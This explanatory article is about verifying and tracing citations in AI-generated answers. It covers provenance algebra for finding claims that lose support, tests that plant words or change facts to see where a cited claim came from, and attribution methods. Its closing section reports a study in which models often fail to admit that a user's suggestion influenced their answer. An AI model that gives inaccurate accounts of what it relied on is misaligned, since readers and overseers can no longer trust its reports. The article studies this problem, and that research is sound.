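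When most claims have good support, a verifier that wrongly rejects even a modest share of them will reject more good claims than bad ones. A single rejection by a mediocre verifier therefore becomes less trustworthy as a system's citations improve. The same is true of better verifiers, though they make fewer mistakes. In the first row, the verifier would also report that 28.6% of claims lack support, when the true figure is 11.0%, so verifier errors may explain part of the difference between published failure rates.

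A verifier can also judge a passage correctly and still give a misleading result, because the evidence for the claim is somewhere else. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 medical questions based on four clinical guidelines and required them to follow every claim with an exact quotation from the guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one case it wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation recommended the aspirin and gave the dose but did not mention the twelfth week.

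Zhang and colleagues then had a language model look for the missing details in the guideline sections each model had read. Adding the evidence it found raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5, and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Most of the claims with inadequate quotations therefore needed a longer or a second quotation. Deleting every inadequate quotation would have left more than half of Claude Opus 5's claims without a citation, although the model had usually read the evidence for them. The same language model judged support at both stages, and its initial verdicts on a sample of 70 claims agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

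It is therefore worth searching the other sources the model received before accepting a removal for lack of support. Amani and colleagues found that a substantial share of chatbot claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, but not by the citation beside the claim. The citation beside such a claim is wrong and deserves removal, but the claim can keep its wording and cite the page that supports it.

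### How often the claim itself is false

Even if the check was right and the source does not support the claim, the claim may still be true. In the bridge example, C2 is the claim that the bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day, and it cites S3, which gives four possibilities.

| | S3 supports the claim | S3 does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | S3 gives 40,000, and the count is right | The count is right, but S3 is about another bridge |
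| **The claim is false** | S3 gives 40,000, but its counter was faulty | The model invented the figure, and S3 has no traffic data |

A support check tests whether the cited source backs a claim, not whether the claim is true. It therefore passes the false claim based on the faulty counter and rejects the true claim that cites a page about another bridge. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a claim can match an outdated guideline perfectly and still be wrong.

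A failed check is evidence against a claim only if false claims fail more often than true ones. As an invented example, suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and 40% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones fail the check. Then 360 true claims and 80 false ones fail, so a failed claim has about an 18% chance of being false, compared with 10% before the check. That is a good reason to look again, but deleting every failed claim would remove 4.5 true claims for each false one.

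How a citation fails affects how likely the claim is to be wrong. If a reliable page gives a different traffic figure, the claim is probably wrong, but a page that doesn't mention traffic provides no evidence either way. A checker that reports both as "unsupported" discards the most useful information it has about the claim. Xu and colleagues distinguish between pages that conflict with a claim and pages that don't address it, and that distinction is worth keeping in any record of a removal.

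Few studies measure both support and truth. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes close by testing cited and uncited statements separately. The researchers turned 100 published survey papers into research tasks and collected reports from six systems in July 2025. For each cited statement, they used GPT-4o to find the most relevant passage on the cited page and judge whether the statement was consistent with it. For uncited statements, they first excluded common knowledge and anything that the report's references already supported. They then used two Gemini models with web access to judge each remaining statement three times, and took the majority verdict on whether it was correct.

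| System | Cited statements consistent with their source | Uncited statements judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.9% | 98.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.4% | 82.2% |

Most uncited statements were correct by this measure, even from systems that cited badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on uncited statements, although more than half of its cited statements did not match their sources. OpenAI's o3 did worst on both uncited accuracy and citation match. Six systems are too few to establish how the two rates are related, but the table gives no reason to assume that a system with poor citations also gets its uncited facts wrong.

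However, the two columns describe different statements, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the cited statements that failed were true. The uncited statements are a poor substitute for remaining claims because the model may have omitted citations mostly for well-known facts that are easy to get right, whereas a remaining claim originally had a source. The accuracy of remaining claims could easily be lower than the 82% to 98% in the table. The verdicts also come from two language models in the same family as three of the systems tested.

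Two of the errors Li and colleagues describe show how little a bad citation can reveal about the claim. OpenAI Deep Research described a training method correctly and linked to the right paper, but attributed the work to a researcher who was not among its authors. Removing the citation would leave the wrong name in place and take away the link that readers could use to correct it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that cameras in buses and trains are an established way to count passengers. As an example, it described a system that achieved "high accuracy" and cited an invented web address. The general statement may well be true, but the example has no known source.

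The claim-level factuality scores from Amani and colleagues are more direct evidence. On ChatGPT, claims supported by a page the answer cited elsewhere averaged 3.35 out of 5, only slightly below claims with a correct citation beside them. Scores were clearly lower only where no retrieved page supported the claim. A citation to the wrong page is therefore a weak sign of error. These averages cover one product and do not show what share of the claims in each group were false.

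Agnoli and colleagues checked 861 of Google's medical overviews for factual errors and found none in 93.4% of them. Since the cited pages didn't support a large share of the statements in the full set of overviews, most of those unsupported statements were probably not wrong, or at least not in a way the grading could detect.

No study appears to have measured how often claims are true after a clean-up step removes their citations. Researchers would need to run a real clean-up step on finished answers, collect the claims that lost their citations, and have people check them against independent sources. The checkers would also need to judge similar claims that kept their citations, without knowing which were which. Until someone does this, nobody can reliably estimate how likely a claim that has lost its citation is to be false.

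## Finding which claims have lost their support

When a source must be removed, someone has to work out which claims depended on it. Searching for the source's marker misses claims such as C4 in the bridge example (89% of the design limit) and doesn't show whether a claim's other sources still support it.

Decades ago, computer scientists worked out how to find claims that have lost their support, first in programs that store beliefs and later in databases. The calculation is simple, but it needs a record of what supports each claim, and AI answers rarely include one.

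### Storing beliefs with their reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores each belief with its *justifications*. A justification is a set of other beliefs that together give enough reason to hold this one, and a belief can have several. When one justification fails, the program keeps the belief if another remains. Otherwise it withdraws the belief, which may still be true, and rechecks everything that relied on it.

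Circular reasoning can hide a claim's loss of support. Suppose the record contains one calculation that gets the 25% rise in C3 from the 40,000 in C2 and the 32,000 in S4, and another that gets the 40,000 from the 25% rise and the 32,000. If S3 disappears, C2 still has a justification that uses C3, and C3 still has one that uses C2. A program that only counted justifications would keep both claims, although no source now gives a 2024 figure.

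The remedy is to require every chain of reasons to end in evidence. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) adapts Doyle's method to an organisation's shared knowledge base and treats claims that justify each other as unsupported if no evidence lies beneath them. Its update visits each affected claim at most once, so even a change that reaches the whole knowledge base remains manageable.

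Johan de Kleer's 1986 variant stores each belief with the sets of starting assumptions that would support it. C1, the year the bridge opened, would have two sets, {S1} and {S2}, while C3 would have one, {S3, S4}. Removing a source means crossing out every set that contains it. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists what-if analysis among the variant's advantages, because the program can compare different assumptions without recalculating everything. An editor could use this to see which claims would lose their support before removing a source.

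### Plus for alternatives, times for joint support

Databases face the same problem when someone deletes a row that earlier results relied on. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, gave each input row a symbol and showed how to calculate a formula for each row of a result. The formulas follow a few rules of school algebra:

- *a* + *b* means that either input is enough.
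- *a* · *b* means that the result needs both.
- 0 stands for missing data, and 1 for data that is always available.
- 0 + *a* = *a*, so an alternative survives when the other input disappears.
- 0 · *a* = 0, so a joint result disappears with either of its inputs.

Deleting an input means replacing its symbol with zero and simplifying. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) illustrates this with a table of five employees in two departments. A query that lists the departments returns the first with the formula *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ and the second with *r*₁ + *r*₂, because any one employee is enough to put a department on the list. Deleting one employee from each department leaves *p*₁ + *p*₂ and *r*₁, so both departments stay on the list. If the second department's last employee is also deleted, that department's formula becomes zero and it drops off the list.

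A plain list of contributing inputs cannot replace the formula. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results draw on the inputs *r* and *s*, but their formulas are 2*s*² + *rs* and 2*r*² + *rs*. The coefficients count the ways of reaching the result, and the exponents count how often each way uses an input. Setting *r* to zero leaves 2*s*² for the first result and nothing for the second, a difference no one could predict from the list {*r*, *s*} alone.

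Citation markers are exactly such a list, which is why C1 and C3 look alike although only C3 needs both of its sources.

The older methods contain the same information in another form. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a record-keeping system for automated research, explains how the forms correspond. If a source is essential to a claim, that source appears in every one of Doyle's justifications, every one of de Kleer's sets, and every term of the formula. A developer can therefore use whichever form is easiest to store.

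### The bridge example in full

Deciding whether a claim keeps its support only requires giving each source the value 1 if it is available and 0 if it is not. The claim keeps its support if there is at least one way to reach it from the available sources.

| Claim | Recorded support | With S3 = 0 | Result | Had S3's marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: opened in 1931 | S1 + S2 | S1 + S2 | stands | no |
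| C2: 40,000 vehicles a day | S3 | 0 | falls | yes |
| C3: up 25% since 2019 | S3 · S4 | 0 · S4 = 0 | falls | yes |
| C4: at 89% of design limit | C2 · S4 | 0 · S4 = 0 | falls | no |
| C5: painted green | none | none | unchanged | no |

Three claims lose their support, although only two of them had S3's marker. C4 loses its support because its formula includes C2, whose value is now zero. C5 had no recorded support to lose, so a program should report it separately from the claims that the removal affected. An editor who considers the bridge's colour common knowledge could give C5 the value 1 instead.

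C3 and C4 both use the 40,000 from C2, but the table records this only for C4. This matters if someone later finds another source, S5, that gives 40,000. C2's formula becomes S3 + S5, which restores both C2 and C4. C3 stays at zero, although S4 and S5 together give the same 25% rise. Recording C3 as C2 · S4 would have restored it too. A claim that uses another claim's figure is therefore best linked to that claim.

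The record also has to include earlier removals. C1 still has support if either S1 or S2 is removed, but not if both are. If the program checks each removal as if it were the first, it can approve both and leave C1 without a source.

A short procedure can find the claims that have lost their support. For each claim, the record lists the alternative sets of sources and other claims that can support it. A set supports the claim only if all its members remain.

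```
function supported(removed):
    standing = all sources except those in removed
    repeat:
        for each claim not yet in standing:
            if every item in one of its alternatives is in standing:
                add the claim to standing
    until a full pass adds no claim
    return the claims in standing

before = supported(nothing)
after  = supported(every source removed so far)

lost support      = claims in before but not in after
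never had support = claims not in before
```

With S3 removed, the procedure starts from S1, S2 and S4. The first pass adds C1. The second pass adds nothing, because C2 and C3 depend on S3, C4 depends on C2, and C5 has no alternatives, so the procedure stops. It reports that C2, C3 and C4 lost their support and that C5 never had any. Because the procedure adds a claim only when its support is already on the list, two claims that support only each other are never added.

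The reason for the removal determines what the program should set to zero. If S3 doesn't exist or its publisher has retracted it, the program should set S3 to zero in every formula. If a verifier has found only that S3 doesn't support C3, the program should delete S3 from C3's formula and leave C2's formula unchanged.

A source that the system may use but not show needs different values. Amsterdamer and colleagues describe using security levels, from public to top secret. A plus sign gives the less restrictive of two levels, and a product gives the more restrictive. If S3 is confidential and the other sources are public, then C2, C3 and C4 are confidential and C1 is public. All four claims keep their support, and the editor knows which ones a public reader cannot check.

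### Where the calculation breaks on real answers

A database query specifies how its inputs combine. A language model outputs only sentences and citation markers, so the formulas for how its sources combine have to come from somewhere else.

No single rule works for every claim. Treating all sources as alternatives wrongly keeps C3, and treating them all as necessary wrongly drops C1 when either of its sources is removed. Checking every combination of sources would show which ones support the claim, but a claim with four sources has 15 combinations. After a removal, it is usually enough to test the claim against the remaining sources.

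Sentences with several claims cause a different error. Suppose the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day" and cites S1 for the date and S3 for the traffic figure. If the program treated the sources as alternatives, it would keep the traffic figure after S3 is removed. If it treated them as joint support, it would also delete the date, which S1 still supports. The program therefore has to split the sentence into separate claims before it can write any formula.

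Inferences between sentences are even harder to detect because nothing marks which earlier claims they depend on. The word "therefore" in C4 suggests that C4 follows from something earlier but doesn't identify what. If the model had written only "It is at 89% of its design limit", a program would have to detect the calculation without that clue.

Totals don't fit a simple choice between standing and falling. In the table from Amsterdamer and colleagues, the three salaries in the first department are 20, 10 and 15, which add up to 45. Deleting the third employee doesn't remove the total but changes it to 30. Storing the total for every possible set of deletions would take exponentially many entries, so they attach each employee's symbol to that employee's salary:

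*p*₁⊗20 + *p*₂⊗10 + *p*₃⊗15

The sign ⊗ links each number to its source, so setting *p*₃ to zero removes that source's number and leaves a sum of 30. An answer that adds up figures from several studies needs the same kind of record. If one study is removed, the remaining studies support a different total, and a program that recorded only the citations can't calculate the new total.

Removing a source can also create support for a claim. "No traffic count after 2019 is available" is false while S3 is among the sources, but it is consistent with the sources that remain after S3 is removed. Formulas with only plus and times cannot represent this, because setting a symbol to zero can only take support away. Doyle's system could handle such cases because its justifications can also list beliefs that must be absent. For database formulas, *Data Flow Control* (2026) notes that there is still no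 universally accepted way to treat operations such as difference, which returns the rows of one table that are missing from another. Amsterdamer and colleagues proposed an approach but called it "probably not the last word".

In a database, running everything again would avoid these difficulties. *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries* (2020) describes deleting a row and rerunning the operations as a valid way to find the consequences, though much slower than evaluating stored formulas. But a language model that writes the answer again without S3 may choose different facts and wording, so C4's absence from the new answer doesn't show that C4 depended on S3.

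### Keeping the links from the start

The most exact solution is to let a database produce the answer. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) turns documents into a graph of short statements, each linked to the words it came from. A query over the graph then calculates the answer and its formula, and a reader can trace each symbol in the formula back to the source text.

El Amrani and Galárraga demonstrate the system on 400 questions that require combining several facts, and the formulas exposed errors even when the final answer was correct. Sometimes the program had extracted a statement that the text didn't make, and sometimes the query combined statements wrongly. The algebra's results depend on the accuracy of the extracted statements. The method also works better for questions with a short, definite answer than for requests for several paragraphs of prose.

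Other systems still answer in prose but state the evidence explicitly first. In *PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model breaks the retrieved text into short facts relevant to the question before it drafts an answer. A separate step scores how well these facts support the draft, and a low score triggers a revision. With GPT-4o mini, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 95.1% on 1,000 questions whose answers are short phrases in a text, and from 71.2% to 73.3% on 1,000 biomedical questions.

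The system saves the facts, the draft, the score and the final answer, which would give a later editor a list of premises to work from. But the score covers the whole answer, so the saved record doesn't show which facts each claim needs. Huang and colleagues also tested the splitting only through its effect on accuracy, so a fact that had lost an important condition could go unnoticed.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should record a full graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims while they work. The graph would label each link as "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". They consider ordinary activity logs insufficient because a log shows which pages an agent opened and which programs it ran, but not which passage supports which sentence. Reconstructing the reasoning afterwards is too late to stop errors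 from building up, and some of the reasoning cannot be recovered.

Their main measure, *provenance coverage*, is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. In the bridge example, it would show the damage far better than counting markers. Before the removal, three of the five claims (60%) have a marker, and four (80%) have a complete path if the record includes C4's calculation. Afterwards, two claims (40%) still have a marker, but only C1 (20%) has a complete path.

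The proposed graph would need changes to work with the procedure above. It measures how strongly a source supports a claim, but its definitions don't specify whether two supporting sources are alternatives or are both necessary. The definitions also allow no links out of a claim, so C4 couldn't rest directly on C2. The 40,000 figure would need its own reasoning step, with links to both claims. The proposal is a position paper, and the perfect scores it gives for a transparent system come from a constructed example.

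### Rebuilding the links afterwards

Most answers have no record of which sources support which claims, so someone has to infer these links from the finished text and whatever the system saved. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for questions about scholarly papers, uses a second model to split each answer into claims and evidence. It then matches these with claims it has already extracted from the papers. This works with any model's answers because it doesn't require access to how the answer was produced.

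Matching finds sources that resemble a claim, but resemblance is a weaker relation than support. Rasheed and colleagues point out that support, unlike similarity between texts, runs in only one direction, and that a paper refuting a claim in favour of a treatment can resemble that claim as closely as a paper confirming it. A verifier would have to check each match before it became part of a formula.

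Research agents add another difficulty, because several models pass material to each other and each may rewrite it. One model searches, another writes notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a way to follow a sentence back through these stages:

1. A model finds the passages in the orchestrator's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator introduced the unsupported content.
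2. If they do, the program sets aside passages without citations and checks whether the rest still support the sentence.
3. It then keeps only the passages whose citations also appear beside the sentence, and checks again.
4. If the sentence passes, the program repeats the process for the model that wrote each passage, until it reaches an original document.

The third step is close to what is needed after a removal. Repeating the check without any passage that cites S3 would show whether the remaining material still supports the sentence.

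In AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the faults in final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's faults concerned citations. In these cases, the content was faithful to the orchestrator's inputs, but a citation was missing or incomplete, or the input passage had none. Where the orchestrator only failed to copy a citation, its inputs still contain that citation, which is a good reason to keep them. The method used to trace these faults makes a fair number of mistakes. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it agreed with human annotators on the type of fault in 76% of cases and picked out the right supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

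Intermediate notes are the weak point in such a chain. In AI-Q's research notes, 70.8% of the sampled sentences contained a fault, compared with 3.8% of the snippets copied from single documents. Giving the orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes raised the share of sentences supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information did about as well, at 69.6%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Snippets also make removals easier to handle because each one belongs to a single source.

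Each claim also needs links to the later claims that build on it. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe DRIFT, an auditing system they built that keeps a ledger of the claims an agent makes while it works. The ledger records where the agent introduced each claim, where it first mattered, and which later steps used it. DRIFT then grades the support for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting, and traces the unsupported ones through the later steps. If C2 lost its source, such a ledger should lead to C4 even though C4 has no marker.

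Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on 1,000 agent records in which experts had marked the faulty steps. They measured success with F1, a score that combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that get flagged.

| | One model reads the whole record | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for finding faulty steps | 22–34% | 48–55% |
| Correctly identifying the first faulty step | 10–16% | 20–24% |

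The ranges cover four models. DRIFT clearly helps, but it usually fails to identify the first faulty step, and on the harder records it succeeded only 7% to 12% of the time. The test scored the flagged steps, not the links between claims, so it gives only indirect evidence about how complete the ledger is.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) measured the links more directly in conversations between users and AI agents. One agent told a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A method that searched the whole conversation in a single pass pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. Tokengeist traced the statement to an earlier step, then traced that step back in the same way. This showed that the agent had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance entry from a booking record.

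On four openly available models, single-pass methods recovered 11% to 38% of the original sources, while step-by-step tracing recovered 82% to 94%. Single-pass methods fail when the final statement appears to depend only on an intermediate message that already contains the source's content, which Tang and colleagues call *provenance collapse*. C4 has the same structure, since it reaches S3 only through C2. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked samples and disputed cases, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Tokengeist also links whole messages and doesn't distinguish joint from alternative support. In the insurance case, the refund depends on both the health reason and the insurance entry, but the graph alone wouldn't show that both are needed.

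Inferring the links remains the unsolved part of the problem. Even *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to AI agents' stored memories, takes its links from annotations and leaves text-based inference for future work.

If a finished answer has no usable record, a verifier can test each claim twice, first against all the sources and then against those that remain. In the bridge example, C1 should pass both times and C5 should fail both times. C2, C3 and C4 should pass and then fail, so they are the claims that lost support. The comparison needs no formulas, and it finds C4 despite its missing marker if the verifier can do the arithmetic.

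Its weakness is that it relies on two verdicts for each claim. If a verifier were right 77.4% of the time, as MiniCheck is on its standard test, and its errors on the two checks were independent, it would identify only 60% of the claims that lost support and wrongly report a loss for 17% of those that kept it. Real errors on nearly identical checks probably coincide more often, which would reduce the false reports. Even so, a long answer would produce enough false reports that a person should review the list before anyone deletes a sentence.

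## Finding out whether the claim came from the removed source

Comparing a claim with the remaining sources shows whether it still has support, but not where the model got it. In the bridge example, a fault in the traffic counter used for S3 would make C2 wrong too if the model took the 40,000 from S3. But the model may have taken the figure from another page it didn't cite. If that page reports a separate, sound count, the answer should cite it. If the figure came from the model's memory, there is no document to check, and the training data may have included the same faulty report.

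A correct citation doesn't show that a claim came from the cited source, because the marker looks the same in all three cases. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that four of the six models tested attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims they wrote from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the sources. The two smallest models cited both kinds of claim less often. Finding a claim's origin therefore requires changing the model's input and checking whether the answer changes.

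### Planting the claim's words in another source

Wallat and colleagues devised a test in 2024 to detect citations that follow a source's wording instead of its content. They used Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations, and gave it real users' questions with five retrieved documents for each. They then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four words or word fragments, into another document and ran the model again. The phrase adds no evidence, so a model that cites what it used should not cite the altered document because of it.

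Command R+ did so in 12% of cases when the phrase went into a random document. The rate was 57%, as quoted earlier, for relevant documents the first answer hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7B means 7 billion parameters), and added a control. Their main version works as follows:

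1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program picks the four consecutive words of a sentence that have the most characters and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.
4. The program makes the same check with nothing planted and subtracts that rate.

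The result is the share of citations that moved because of the planted words:

P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

In this version the second term is zero by design. Taking the four words out restores the original input, and the model always picks the most likely next word, so it writes its original answer, which did not cite that passage. In another version, the control reversed the result. The program planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. The model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with the words planted. Without them, it cited the passages 100% of the time, because the program had chosen passages that the original answer cited.

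The control also explains why Khan and Bhuyan count every answer, not just those that repeat the phrase. The four words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted, so their presence doesn't show that the planting had any effect.

| Question set | Passages from | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
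| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still among its passages.

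Training a model to answer correctly did not make its citations more faithful in this test. Khan and Bhuyan compared the model with three search agents that other researchers had built from it using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, did not differ detectably from the original model on any question set. The third, R-Search, had higher rates on all four, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3 percentage points. The test could reliably detect changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. The agents also worked from fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches.

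A moved citation doesn't prove that the claim came from memory. In the Joker case, the model may have read the answer in the Ledger article both times and attached the wrong marker the second time. Khan and Bhuyan offer another possible explanation. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage contained the claim's words after the planting, so the model may have cited it because it was following the instruction. They did not check by hand how often this happened.

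The test is better evidence about the citation markers than about where the claim came from. If four stray words can move a citation, its placement depends partly on where similar wording appears. *How Do LLMs Cite?* also suggests this. According to Abbas and colleagues, it found that one 8B model chose its citations using shallow rules, in parallel with writing the answer.

### Changing the fact in the source

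An editor could test this more directly by changing 40,000 to 43,000 in S3 and asking the question again. If the new answer gives 43,000, the model is reading S3. If it still gives 40,000, the figure comes from the model's memory or from another source.

Abbas and colleagues did this on a large scale. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and ran the model again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model repeated that date with two citations. When the passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, the same model gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages that now contradicted it.

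By this measure, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Across five Qwen models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest rate, 15.7%. The result depends heavily on how implausible the false date is.

| Distance between the false date and the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
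| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date two centuries off does so partly because the date is implausible, so the top row is probably the best estimate of how often these two models relied on memory when nothing looked wrong. In about a quarter of the 14B model's cases, its answer included the false value, the value from memory and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages.

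Anyone who tries this test has to change every copy of the value. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true year in a title. Correcting this cut the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether verifiers could identify claims that came from the model's memory by their lack of support. Four verifiers did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a source that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect verifiers to fail with ordinary sources. But in this experiment the edited passages contradicted the remembered values, and the verifiers still didn't notice. The result partly reflects weak verifiers, and better ones might have caught the contradictions.

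### Removing sources and measuring the effect

*Leave-one-out testing* removes one source at a time and measures how much less likely the model is to write the claim without it. The usual score is the drop in the natural logarithm of the probability of the claim's words. The invented figures below show how the test would work on two claims from the bridge example.

| Claim | Source removed | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in log-probability |
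|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2: 40,000 vehicles a day | S3 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| C1: opened in 1931 | S1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| C1: opened in 1931 | S2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| C1: opened in 1931 | S1 and S2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 |

C2 clearly depends on S3. C1 seems to depend on neither of its sources until both are removed, because either one alone is enough to produce the claim. Redundancy can hide a source's influence in this way, and it is common because a search often returns several pages with the same fact.

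Testing every source also takes time. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the work by removing many sources at once. Their method treats each sentence of the retrieved text as a source and has three steps:

1. Remove a random half or so of the sentences, and record how probable the model's original statement is without them.
2. Repeat this, typically 32 times, with a different random selection each time.
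3. Fit a formula that predicts the statement's log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), from which sentences were present.

The formula is a simple sum:

log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is 1 if its sentence was present and 0 if not, and each *w* is that sentence's influence score. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, which is why so few runs are enough. In one example, 32 runs gave a good fit for a text of 98 sentences, because the statement depended mainly on two of them. In tests with two small models on three sets of tasks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out testing and three methods that need less computing at finding the sentences whose removal mattered. It takes about 32 times as much computing as generating the original answer, but the same runs can score every statement in that answer.

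Removing several sources at once partly solves the problem of redundancy. S1 and S2 are both missing in about a quarter of the runs, so ContextCite would give each of them some credit for C1. But because ContextCite adds up a separate score for each source, it can't distinguish a claim that either source could support alone from a claim that needs both. In both cases, each source's presence raises the log-odds by half the full effect on average, so C1's two sources could get the same scores as C3's. Scores also shrink as more sources repeat the same information. If five sources all give the same date, each gets only a sixteenth of the full effect, and the fitting method may round that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on a few extra runs.

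Their method can also miss indirect sources, as did the single-pass methods that Tang and colleagues tested. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", removing the source of the birth year may not affect the age, because the first sentence still gives the birth year. An editor should therefore test C2 first and apply the result to C4, the figure of 89% of the design limit.

A source can also score low because the model can already produce the fact from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested how well removing sources tells apart claims from memory and claims from the passages. They measured how often each method ranked a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out testing scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.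 Both methods measure how much a source adds to a claim's probability, which can be little even when the model read the claim there.

Running the model with no sources has the same weakness. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages. When Abbas and colleagues edited the passages to give false values, the model repeated the false value in 191 of those 220 cases. So a model that gives 40,000 without S3 may still have taken the figure from S3 in its first answer.

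The study's best signal compares the model's predictions with and without the passages at the position of the disputed value. It averaged 0.79, but even among the most suspicious claims, fewer than half came from memory. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which closed commercial models usually do not provide.

### A case of uncited influence

When the probabilities aren't available, a tester can have the model write the answer again without a source and compare the texts. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this in *ProvenAI* for the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A 3B model received ten documents, answered correctly that both were American, and cited exactly the two documents it should have, so its citations were perfect by the usual standards.

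Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document in turn and scored the change in the output from 0 to 1, with 80% of the weight on the answer's words and 20% on its citations. Seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential, as did one of the two cited documents. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that pages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the model's answer.

This case is striking, but it is only one example, and its labels need careful interpretation. The threshold for "influential" was adjusted to the scores in this example, which averaged 0.97. With ten documents and a maximum of 1, even the lowest score must have been about 0.65 or higher. Removing any document, including the "weak" cited one, therefore changed most of the output. The small model may reword its answer whenever its input changes. Faizan and Alharthi ran their citation check on 7,405 questions but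 did not run the removal test on the full set, since it takes about eleven runs per question. This case doesn't show how common uncited influence is.

### Asking the model what it used

Asking the model would be much cheaper than running it repeatedly, if its answer were reliable. Two studies from October 2026 examined such reports.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on 1,708 questions. Each question came with a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The model had to end its response with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then asked each question four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as not influential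 if the model gave that answer in at least three of those four runs, or had not followed the suggestion.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

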